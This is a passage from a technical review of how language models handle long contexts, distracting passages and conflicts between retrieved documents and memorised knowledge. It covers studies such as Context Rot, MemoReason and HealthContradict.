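The formula is equivalent to A(k) = C + R(k) × (U(k) − C). Having the gold document among five raises this model's accuracy by 60 points over its closed-book level, and having it among twenty raises it by 48. Recall therefore has to grow by a factor of 60/48, or 1.25, for accuracy with twenty documents to match accuracy with five. The strong system would need 100% recall at 20 to reach that point, and the weak one would need 69%.

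Extra documents help more when the model knows little about the subject, as with a company's private files. If C is zero, the required factor falls to 90/78, or about 1.15, and the strong system needs a recall of 92%.

Closed-book accuracy slightly overestimates accuracy on the missed questions, so a tester who has measured the floor (accuracy with the gold document removed) should use the floor for C instead. The calculation also changes when questions need several facts. If an answer needs four facts and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are present for only 66% of questions. Raising the rate for each fact to 97% increases that share to 89%, so a longer list of documents can be worth a larger loss in correct use.

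### Losses from length itself

U(k) can fall even when the model can easily find the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a short problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, coding, and adding three numbers from a list of fifty. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the facts and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

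When essays were added to bring the context to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as it did without the essays. But its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler completely, so that the model's attention could reach only the facts and the question. These are the accuracies, in percentages, without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens:

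| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

In the masked run, the models could attend to the same words as in the short version, and only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. To rule out distance, Du and colleagues also placed the facts directly before the question, with the blank spaces in front of both. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, but in this run the models could attend to the spaces. No run removed both the distance and the visible filler, so what the paper attributes to length alone may be two separate effects. In a model that uses RoPE, masked filler in front of everything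 should do no harm, because it doesn't change the distances between the unmasked words.

Larger commercial models lost much less in most of the tests. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in mathematics and no more than 3.1 on any other task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and improved in mathematics. The Claude model lost 6.0 points in mathematics but 67.6 on multiple-choice questions. Length alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Someone running a small open model has more reason to worry about length than someone using a current commercial one.

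The same researchers tried a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from that copy in a second request without the long context. With about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so shortening the input can't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on an established set of document questions. The remedy fails when the model copies the wrong evidence, which the researchers acknowledge limits its use.

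### Distractors that resemble the answer

Models can ignore unrelated essays more easily than most of what a search returns. For the question about the Battle of White Mountain, a passage on the Swedish siege of Prague in 1648 names the right city and war and gives a year. Retrievers rank passages like this highly.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how such passages affect 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if long contexts work badly, but it published its code and the study's design is clear. The researchers planted one sentence in a long text and kept that sentence and the question the same while they tested eight text lengths and eleven positions for the sentence.

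In one test, models had to find the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate. The answer planted in the text was to write every week. The researchers also wrote four distractors, including the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it more than others, and these differences grew as the text got longer. When the models failed, the Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

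Accuracy fell faster as the text grew when the planted sentence was less similar to the question. The models did well on the same pairs of questions and sentences in short texts, so the pairs themselves were not too hard. Chroma found that the planted sentence's position had no notable effect in this task. All 18 models also did better, on average, when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

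A further test used 306 questions about chat histories. Each model answered once from the full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, averaging 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved their answers to both versions, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both. This comparison is close to what a developer faces, but it can't show why the models did better with the short version, which removes the length, the distractors and the need to search all at once.

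### What long-context tests ask

Developers have often advertised long context windows with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which plants one sentence in unrelated text and asks about it. This test is easy because the question usually shares words with the planted sentence, nothing else in the text resembles that sentence, and the model has nothing to combine. A keyword search could often find the answer. The test becomes harder when the question and the sentence use different words. In an example Chroma gives from a test called NoLiMa, the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, but the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

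*MRCR*, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, adds distractors. The context is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking eight times for a story about a lighthouse, and gets a different reply each time. The model has to reproduce a specified reply, such as the third. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches that reply, so a score of 90% does not mean that 90% of answers were right.

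*GraphWalks* requires the model to combine information from different parts of the context. The context is a long list of links between randomly named points, and the model has to list the points that can be reached from a given start in a given number of steps. With the links A→B, A→C and B→D, one step from A reaches B and C, and a second step reaches D. The answer is scored by F1, calculated as for word overlap in summaries but with points instead of words. If the answer key has ten points and the model lists eight of them and no others, it scores 16/18, or 89%.

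OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports MRCR scores with eight identical requests. Agentpedia, a website for developers, gives GraphWalks scores for Anthropic's models, taken from the company's June 2026 system card.

| Model | Test | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2 | 100.0% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2 | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
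| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, several steps | 91.1% (256,000 tokens) | 79.4% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, several steps | 85.9% (256,000 tokens) | 68.1% (1 million) |

GPT-6 Astra almost solves a task on which its predecessor lost a quarter of the marks on the longest inputs, so Chroma's 2025 results are a poor guide to how well the best current models handle near-identical passages. GraphWalks scores still fall as the context gets longer, but Chroma points out that a longer context in this test also means a larger graph, which makes the task itself harder.

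A better comparison keeps the length fixed. GraphWalks has a second version that asks only for the points that link directly to a given one. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on this version and 79.4% on the one with several steps. The model could find links almost anywhere in the list, but it was less accurate when it had to follow a chain of them.

All of these models have successors, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a generation behind Gemini 4, scored 75.3% on MRCR and between 52.9% and 88.1% on five other long-context tests. Because scores vary this much between tests, one test is not enough to judge a model. MRCR scores from different sources are comparable only if the text lengths and the number of repeated requests match.

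Supplying a long input may be expensive, even if the model can read a million tokens well. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens, and the price doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. At those rates, supplying an archive of 300,000 tokens would cost $4.80 per question before any discount for reused text, while supplying twenty passages of 300 tokens each would cost about 5 cents.

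### Cutting text without cutting the evidence

Many experiments have found that accuracy falls when researchers shorten the input, the opposite of what we would expect if long contexts do harm. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, argues that such experiments often delete the evidence along with the filler. The cuts may also have removed evidence in the 2024 tests that shortened papers and reports before summarising them.

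Arjmandi cut the same inputs to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length in two ways. One removed the middle of the input, whatever it contained. The other kept all the evidence and removed only other text. The main test was BABILong, which scatters simple facts such as "Mary went to the kitchen" through passages from novels and asks a question that depends on one or more of them. These are the changes in score over 240 questions when a quarter of the input remained, in percentage points:

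| Model | Score with full input | Change, middle removed | Change, evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | −13.8 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | −43.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | −61.3 | +1.7 |

Removing the middle left all the facts in place for fewer than 1% of questions, so the losses in that column are mostly due to missing facts. When the evidence was kept, the two weaker models improved and the two stronger ones hardly changed. On GraphWalks, where each model answered 50 questions, keeping the evidence produced no significant change for any of the four.

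A perfect search system would do what this second method does, so the gains are a rough upper limit on what removing three-quarters of the text can achieve. They may still underestimate what a real system could gain, because a quarter of the BABILong questions had no filler to remove and the typical input was only about 7,000 tokens.

Opus's score of 72% left room for improvement, although Arjmandi attributes its flat result to the model already being at its ceiling. The breakdown by task suggests another reason. On questions that need two facts, Opus scored 90% with no filler and 40% with 32,000 tokens. Cutting those long inputs to a quarter of their length left it at 35%. There were only 20 questions in each group, but the remaining 8,000 tokens or so seem to have done as much harm as the full 32,000. Trimming a list of search results from twenty to ten may likewise help little if the remaining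 ten include the most confusing ones.

Cutting text can also hurt performance even when the evidence is kept. On MRCR, Sonnet lost 11.2 points although the shortened text still contained the requested reply and all the competing replies. Arjmandi attributes this to the loss of the surrounding conversation. In ordinary documents, a paragraph that defines a term or gives the date of a policy can matter in the same way, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

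### Questions that need many passages

For some questions, all of the text is relevant. If a manager asks which complaint appears most often in 500 emails, the answer depends on every email, so a search that returns the 20 best matches isn't enough. Arjmandi included a counting test of this kind, Oolong, and recalculated the correct answer for the items that remained after each cut. None of the three Claude models did significantly better or worse with a quarter of the items than with all of them. A model can therefore count a sample about as well as the full set, but its answer describes only the sample.

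*LooGLE* (2023) found that adding retrieval did not generally improve answers to questions whose evidence was spread through a long document. *NeedleChain* (2026) tests this difficulty by supplying only text that is necessary for the answer. A parallel version hides the evidence among irrelevant text, so testers can distinguish failures to combine evidence from failures to find it.

The number of linked steps can matter more than the number of tokens. *ProgramDistill* (2026) shows this for coding agents restoring missing features in web applications. As the depth of dependent repairs rose from 1 to 8, the average score of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came in the first four levels, but scores kept falling afterwards. Scores also fell with depth among runs of similar length. Code repair is very different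 from answering questions about documents, but the GraphWalks results suggest the same.

One option is to split the text into parts, have the model process each part, and merge the results. This harmed most summaries in the tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but Xu et al. (2026), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, explain why a weaker model working in chunks can beat GPT-4o reading a very long input at once. A model's errors grow at an increasing rate as its input lengthens, and at some point they outweigh the losses from splitting and merging. Splitting works well for a question whose parts can be answered separately, such as how many complaints each email contains, but poorly for one that depends on a chain of evidence. In a chain, the importance of a detail in one part may depend on another part that the model processing it hasn't read.

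### Long searches

An agent that runs its own searches adds to its context with every page it opens, so the builder no longer chooses k directly. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four large open models on difficult research questions, allowing up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered answers marked as unconfirmed. This happened long before their windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full.

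On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these ways. Such endings were also common among its failed runs on questions it usually got right, so many runs probably stopped too early. Asking the model to continue lowered the rate only to 57.8%.

Harder questions produce longer searches, so the link between length and failure doesn't prove that length causes failure. Xia and colleagues therefore compared runs of similar length, and found more of these failures where more of the steps had made no progress. Changing the context gives better evidence. When software replaced GLM-4.7's accumulated text with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and the share of runs that gave up or ended in an uncertain wrong answer fell to 1.4%.

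However, the model also searched more. The average number of tool calls rose from 27.7 to 62.8, and the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from zero to 41.6%. The summaries seem to help largely by making the model search for longer.

The best method differed between the two models that the researchers compared in detail. Qwen3.5 did best when it handed parts of the search to sub-agents that returned only their conclusions, which raised its average accuracy over three sets of questions from 54.4% to 64.9%. The same method was the weakest of the seven tried on GLM-4.7, though it still raised accuracy from 51.8% without any of these methods to 57.5%. Summarising by length brought GLM-4.7 to 60.4%, and the simpler option of keeping only the last three rounds of search results in full brought it to 59.9%.

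Summaries can lose details that matter later. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in its coding tool that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows for details the notes left out. Instead of managing the context, a builder can run several independent searches and choose among their answers. Xia and colleagues raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points by first discarding the runs that gave up or ended uncertainly. With the same number of tool calls, this method matched or beat context management on the question sets where such runs were less common.

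## Testing whether the model answers from memory instead of the document

Most of the tests so far count an answer as right whether it came from the document or from the model's memory. When the two agree, a correct answer does not show that the model used the document. A system that was tested on Wikipedia articles may be less accurate on a company's contracts, because the model's memory no longer helps.

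### Four tests

Testers have four main ways to separate the two sources. The table applies each to the library question.

| Test | Text supplied | Answer from the document | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book probe | None | None | 1620 |
| Swapped entity | The passage, with 1620 changed to 1626 | 1626 | 1620 |
| Fictitious twin | The passage with every name and number replaced, so that it describes an invented battle in 1583 | 1583 | None |
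| Unanswerable question | A passage on the battle that gives no date | "The passage does not give the year" | 1620 |

The closed-book probe, which asks the model the question without the document, comes first because the other results are hard to interpret without it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. When the false statement concerned the author of a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true author. But several of them, including all the GPT-2 models, couldn't name a single author correctly without the false statement either, so their results don't show that they chose the context over memory.

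A model that answers a question correctly without the document doesn't necessarily answer from memory when it has one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models given a passage did not use an answer they had memorised in more than 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) introduced entity substitution, which replaces the correct answer in a passage with another entity, such as a different person, place or date. The reply is meant to show whether the model used the passage or its memory. The method's weakness is that the rest of the passage stays the same. If a tester changes the location of the Battle of White Mountain from Prague to Lisbon but leaves in the Bohemian rebels, the remaining details are good evidence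 that the passage is wrong.

Jeripity Venkata thinks this explains a large disagreement between early studies. According to Jeripity Venkata's paper, models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time with Longpre's altered passages, while models in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues accepted fluent, purpose-written false passages about 96% of the time. Xie and colleagues' results support this explanation, because the same models resisted passages with swapped entities but readily accepted the fluent ones. The two studies are also three years apart, so differences between the models may account for part of the gap.

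A tester can avoid conflict between the document and the model's memory by making a fictitious version of the document, with all the names and numbers replaced consistently. The new version does not contradict anything the model learned in training, and the model cannot answer questions about it from memory. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much the model gained from what it had already learned about the subject.

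To make a question unanswerable, the tester removes the answer, such as the date "1620", from the document but leaves the subject in. If the model still replies "1620", the answer must come from memory or luck. This test measures how readily a model supplies information missing from the document, which is different from how readily it contradicts what the document says.

### Wrong answers that survive a correct document

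The closed-book probe can also give a measure of stubbornness. If a model gets a question wrong without a document, a correct document should put it right. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, define the *over-reliance rate* as the share of wrong closed-book answers that stay wrong when the model has a correct document:

over-reliance rate = (answers wrong both closed-book and with the correct document) / (answers wrong closed-book)

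The 920 test cases come from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The right answers are based on scientific evidence. Each case has one web page that supports the right answer and another that supports the wrong one. The over-reliance rate uses only the pages that support the right answer.

The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

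| | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closed-book | 203 | 162 |
| Still wrong with the correct page | 135 | 62 |
| Put right by the correct page | 68 | 100 |
| Over-reliance rate | 66.5% | 38.3% |
| Right closed-book, but wrong with the correct page | 141 | 20 |

Llama's rate is 66.5% (135/203), and Meditron's is 38.3% (62/162). The paper gives no rate for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was wrong in 22.5% of cases without a document and in 2.5% with the correct page, so at most one in nine of its wrong answers can have remained once it had the page.

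The over-reliance rate can include errors that reliance on memory didn't cause. The last row of the table shows that Llama got 141 questions wrong with the correct page that it had answered correctly without it, about a fifth of its right answers. Reliance on memory can't explain those errors, because Llama's answers from memory were right. The pages average 2,347 words, and Llama seems to have read many of them badly. Some of the 135 answers that stayed wrong probably have the same cause. With only two possible answers, a model that ignored both its memory and the page and guessed at random would have an over-reliance rate of 50%.

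The number of cases also exaggerates how much evidence there is. The models answered each of the 81 questions only once without a document, and Zhang and colleagues counted that answer in every case that used the question. Llama's 203 wrong answers therefore come from far fewer separate mistakes. Anyone who uses the over-reliance rate should also report the share of right answers that become wrong when the model is given the correct document. If both are high, the model probably has trouble reading the document.

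### The same document with invented names

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful use so far of fictitious variants of real documents. It uses 100 short documents on well-known subjects, including the Apollo programme and Toyota, most of them introductions to Wikipedia articles. The researchers wrote 12 questions for each document and made ten fictitious variants of it, which gave 1,200 original questions and 12,000 fictitious ones to compare with them.

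Replacing names and numbers at random would produce nonsense, so the researchers turned each document into a template with rules for the replacements. If nine injured and five dead add up to fourteen casualties, the invented numbers must add up too. Events must stay in order, and people's ages must be realistic. Software chose numbers that satisfied the rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed names, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia and the web to make sure they didn't match anything real. They also softened descriptions that would identify the original, such as calling someone the greatest sprinter. Claude drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people corrected them over about 200 hours. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes.

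Each document has 12 questions, three for each of four tasks: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inference. For each task, the answer to one question changes when the document's names and numbers change, the answer to another stays the same, and the third question has no answer in the document. The models were instructed to use only the document and to reply "Cannot be determined" when it did not give enough information to answer.

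One fictitious document dates the liberation of Velanthor to 1938 and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council to 1949. When asked how many years passed between the two, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9 instead of 11.

The table gives results for all nine models. The first two columns of figures cover all the questions, and the other two cover only the arithmetic, time and inference questions whose answers change.

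| Model | Accuracy, real documents | Accuracy, fictitious twins | Change on reasoning questions (points) | Errors on the twins that repeat the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | 2.3% |
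| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 | 2.5% |

Every model did worse on the twins. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7%, comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on the 100 inference questions whose answers change, and its 95% interval runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points. Across all the reasoning questions whose answers change, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Over the whole test they lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points, because the drop was less consistent on the other questions. Where the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse on the twins.

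A difference of a few percentage points matters more for a strong model than it seems to. Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, so it made nearly 1.8 times as many mistakes on unfamiliar material.

If models fill gaps in a document from memory, they should correctly decline unanswerable questions more often when the document is about an invented twin, because they can recall facts about Toyota, for example, but not about its twin. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Gemma did decline correctly more often on the twins, by 4.2 and 2.3 points. But OLMo-3-7B-Think did so less often, by 5.5 points, and the other six models showed no significant change.

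### Memory as a help in reading

If models answered from memory instead of the document, their wrong answers on the twins should often match the correct answers for the real subject. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions did.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an invented name like Velanthor gives the model no cue to recall facts about the real country behind the template. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran another version on four models that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The real names could now prompt the models to recall the original figures, but still only 2.0% to 3.2% of errors repeated them.

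Familiarity with a subject therefore seems to help a model follow a text, though it also sometimes leads the model to answer from memory instead. In a passage about the Battle of White Mountain, a reader who knows that Frederick V was called the "Winter King" will see at once that a sentence using his name and another using the nickname concern the same man. If the names are invented, the reader has to work out the connection from the passage. Something similar may happen in the models, although the researchers say they have not identified the mechanism.

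Strange names could also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to memory. To test this, the researchers changed only the names or only the numbers and dates in the questions whose answers stay the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed. Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed, so strange names can't be the whole explanation.

Reasoning at length did not remove the accuracy gap between real and fictitious questions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on the real reasoning questions and by 12.6 on the fictitious ones, so it gained slightly more where memory could help. GPT-OSS-20B became more accurate on both sets when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, but the gap grew from 3.1 points to about 4.4 and stayed there at high effort.

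A developer can use the same method on a small scale. If a system will answer questions about private files, testing it on public documents will overstate its accuracy. Comparing its scores before and after replacing the names and figures in a few dozen of those documents will show roughly by how much.

### Right text, wrong answer

Answering from memory should do the most harm when the memory is out of date. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Later orders amend or replace earlier ones, so the right answer depends on the date in the question. For example, the duty-free baggage allowance for flight crew was $100 in 2012, $300 in 2016 and $150 in 2025. A model answering from memory could easily give an old figure instead of the current one.

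Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 3,050 questions closed-book and again with the gold documents. Pooled together, the models answered 33.9% of items correctly from memory. They answered another 37.0% correctly only when given the documents, and got 29.2% wrong even with the correct text in the context. HealthContradict defines the over-reliance rate as the share of items answered wrongly from memory that stay wrong with the documents, which here is 29.2/(37.0 + 29.2), or 44%.

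The types of error suggest that models override the document less often than that figure implies. When the researchers sorted the wrong answers by type, only 4% to 5% of those given with documents were in the category for either replacing a supplied value with a remembered one or giving a date that conflicts with the source. Overrides alone must be rarer still. About half of the wrong answers were plain factual errors, and some of these may also have come from memory without the classification showing it. Even so, the figures give little support to the paper's statement that models tend to follow a confident memorised answer over the supplied text.

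The documents can cause many other errors, because they mix Bangla and English, most give dates in two calendars, and about half contain tables of tariffs. When given the gold documents, the models answered 74% to 88% of questions correctly if the answer was in a single order, but only 36% to 68% if they had to work out which rule applied some years before or after a given date. For those questions, an answer with the right rule but the wrong date got no credit.

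Two replies show how hard it is to tell whether a wrong answer comes from memory or from misusing the documents. Asked for the legal basis for rule-making in May 2024, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the Customs Act of 1969 instead of the 2023 act that replaced it, both with and without documents. With the documents, it also cited a section of the old act and a manual drawn up under it, which suggests that it had read the documents and chosen the wrong version, although the repeated error looks like memory overriding the text. Gemini correctly recalled that a set of rules came into force on 5 June 2016, then changed its answer to 2 June after misreading the document's date. The documents turned a correct memory into a wrong answer in 5.5% of items.

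Telling a model to rely more on the document won't help a builder if the model already relies on it but uses the wrong clause.

### Summaries written from memory

The same problem is worse when the document is a famous book, because the model may know the whole plot. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write five summaries from the full text and five from memory for each of 25 classics. The two models then acted as judges, comparing every summary from memory with every summary from the text, which made 25 comparisons per book. A book scored +1 each time the judge found the summary from memory more complete and −1 each time it preferred the one from the text, so its total could range from −25 to 25.

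On average, summaries written from the text beat those written from memory, whichever model wrote or judged them. For many books the score was below −20. But the summaries from memory won in some conditions for four books: *The Divine Comedy*, *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −25 and −3 when GPT-4.1 did.

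The researchers read samples for these four books and largely agreed with the judges. They found that Gemini tended to go through a text chapter by chapter, and that some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. They suggest, but did not test, that summarising *The Count of Monte Cristo* from memory avoids the problem of losing material in the middle of its nearly half a million words. A model may also be recalling the many plot summaries that people have written of these books, which already pick out what matters.

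The judges compared the summaries for completeness without seeing the book, so an invented episode could count in a summary's favour. They also always saw the summary written from memory first, so any preference for the first of two texts would have favoured that summary every time.

The experiment also can't show how much of the summaries "from the text" came from the text rather than from memory. The prompt left out the title and author and told the model not to use prior knowledge, but a model will recognise *Hamlet* from a few lines, and nobody checked whether it followed this instruction. The experiment therefore compares memory alone with memory plus the text. Testing a version of *Hamlet* with new names and a changed ending, or a recent novel like most of those that Deng and colleagues used, would separate the effect of the text from that of memory.

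### What tips the balance

When memory and document disagree, the same model may go either way. Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have compared results from three different situations as if they were one, and that a different factor decides the outcome in each:

- The model sees a document and a question. What matters most is how coherent and assertive the document is.
- The model has already stated its own answer when the document arrives. What matters most is how well it knows the fact.
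- The instructions name the source to use. What matters most is the instruction.

The paper tests this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a single false sentence. It sorts the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer for the least and most viewed thirds. The last column comes from a separate run of 100 questions, in which the model was warned that the document might contain errors and instructed to use its own knowledge.

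| Model | Document only, obscure | Document only, well known | After stating its answer, obscure | After stating its answer, well known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
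| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect for most models. When told to use only the document, all five gave the document's false answer every time. When told to keep to their own answers, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly did, but DeepSeek still followed the document 70.8% of the time.

Having already answered also made a difference, at least when the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 84.0% of the time in that case, compared with 98.2% when the prompt only told it what it had said before. DeepSeek's figures in the middle columns are low partly because about a quarter of its replies there were evasive and gave neither answer.

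The paper relies on earlier studies, such as Xie's, for the first part of the framework. Its own experiment used only short, assertive sentences, so it did not compare coherent documents with incoherent ones. Fouilhé and colleagues provide some newer evidence. When they replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, typically by 19 percentage points.

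But coherence may not be the only reason. When the researchers kept the single false sentence but put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between it and the question, the share of answers taken from the context rose from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model. Nobody has explained why the same filler lowered the share in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by up to 28 and 39 percentage points respectively.

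Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as any of the factors above. In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question about a country's capital and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A result from a single prompt therefore depends as much on the wording as on the model.

Larger models relied more on memory, though model families differed widely. Training after the initial stage cut the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral. Developers can't assume that a newer or larger version of a model will use documents the same way the old one did.

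### How much the strength of memory matters

According to earlier work, the more often a fact appeared in a model's training text, the more strongly the model relies on its memory of that fact. Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models gave the true capital more often for countries that appear frequently in training text. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test and found a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the largest. These two were trained on about 120 times as much text as the Pythia models, so they may have learned even obscure capitals well enough that frequency no longer matters. The researchers also had to estimate frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training text.

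The three-regime framework only partly fits these results. It predicts that the strength of memory matters little when the prompt contains one false statement and a question, as Yu's does. That holds for four of the five models in the table above, but not for Llama 4 Maverick or for more than half of the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. The four models that fit may show little difference between obscure and well-known facts because they follow the document almost every time. Many of the models in the larger study had no instruction training and followed the context less often.

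Studies also disagree about what makes a model's memory of a fact strong. In 2024, Marjanović and colleagues found that a model's resistance to a document depended more on how changeable a fact is than on how popular its subject is. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse. Popularity predicted resistance in the runs where the model had already answered, but the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not predict it. The two measures were also unrelated to each other.

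The choice of facts probably explains much of this. The earlier study included facts that change, such as who is prime minister, and frequent edits to these suggest that the training data contains several answers. A film's director doesn't change, so edits to the film's entry are mostly about other things. The newer study also counted edits to the whole entry instead of the specific fact, which could hide a real effect. Popularity is therefore a reasonable guide to which stable facts a model will answer from memory when the document contradicts them. But nobody has shown that it works for prices, office-holders or regulations, where a builder is most likely to need the model to follow the document.

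## Testing whether the model follows documents that are wrong or insufficient

A model that copied whatever its documents contained would do very well on tests of whether models ignore their documents. Testers therefore also need documents that are wrong and documents that don't contain enough information to answer the question.

### Early experiments with false passages

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) reports that models accepted fluent false passages about 96% of the time. The researchers asked each model a question without documents and had it write out the background to its answer. They then replaced the answer with another of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new one. To keep only firmly held answers, they gave the model its own background text as evidence and dropped any question on which it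 then changed its answer.

Each model then chose between its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". The table shows how often four models chose the remembered answer over the passage's, excluding "uncertain" responses.

| Model | Two passages against | One for, one against | Two for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
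| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 83.7% |

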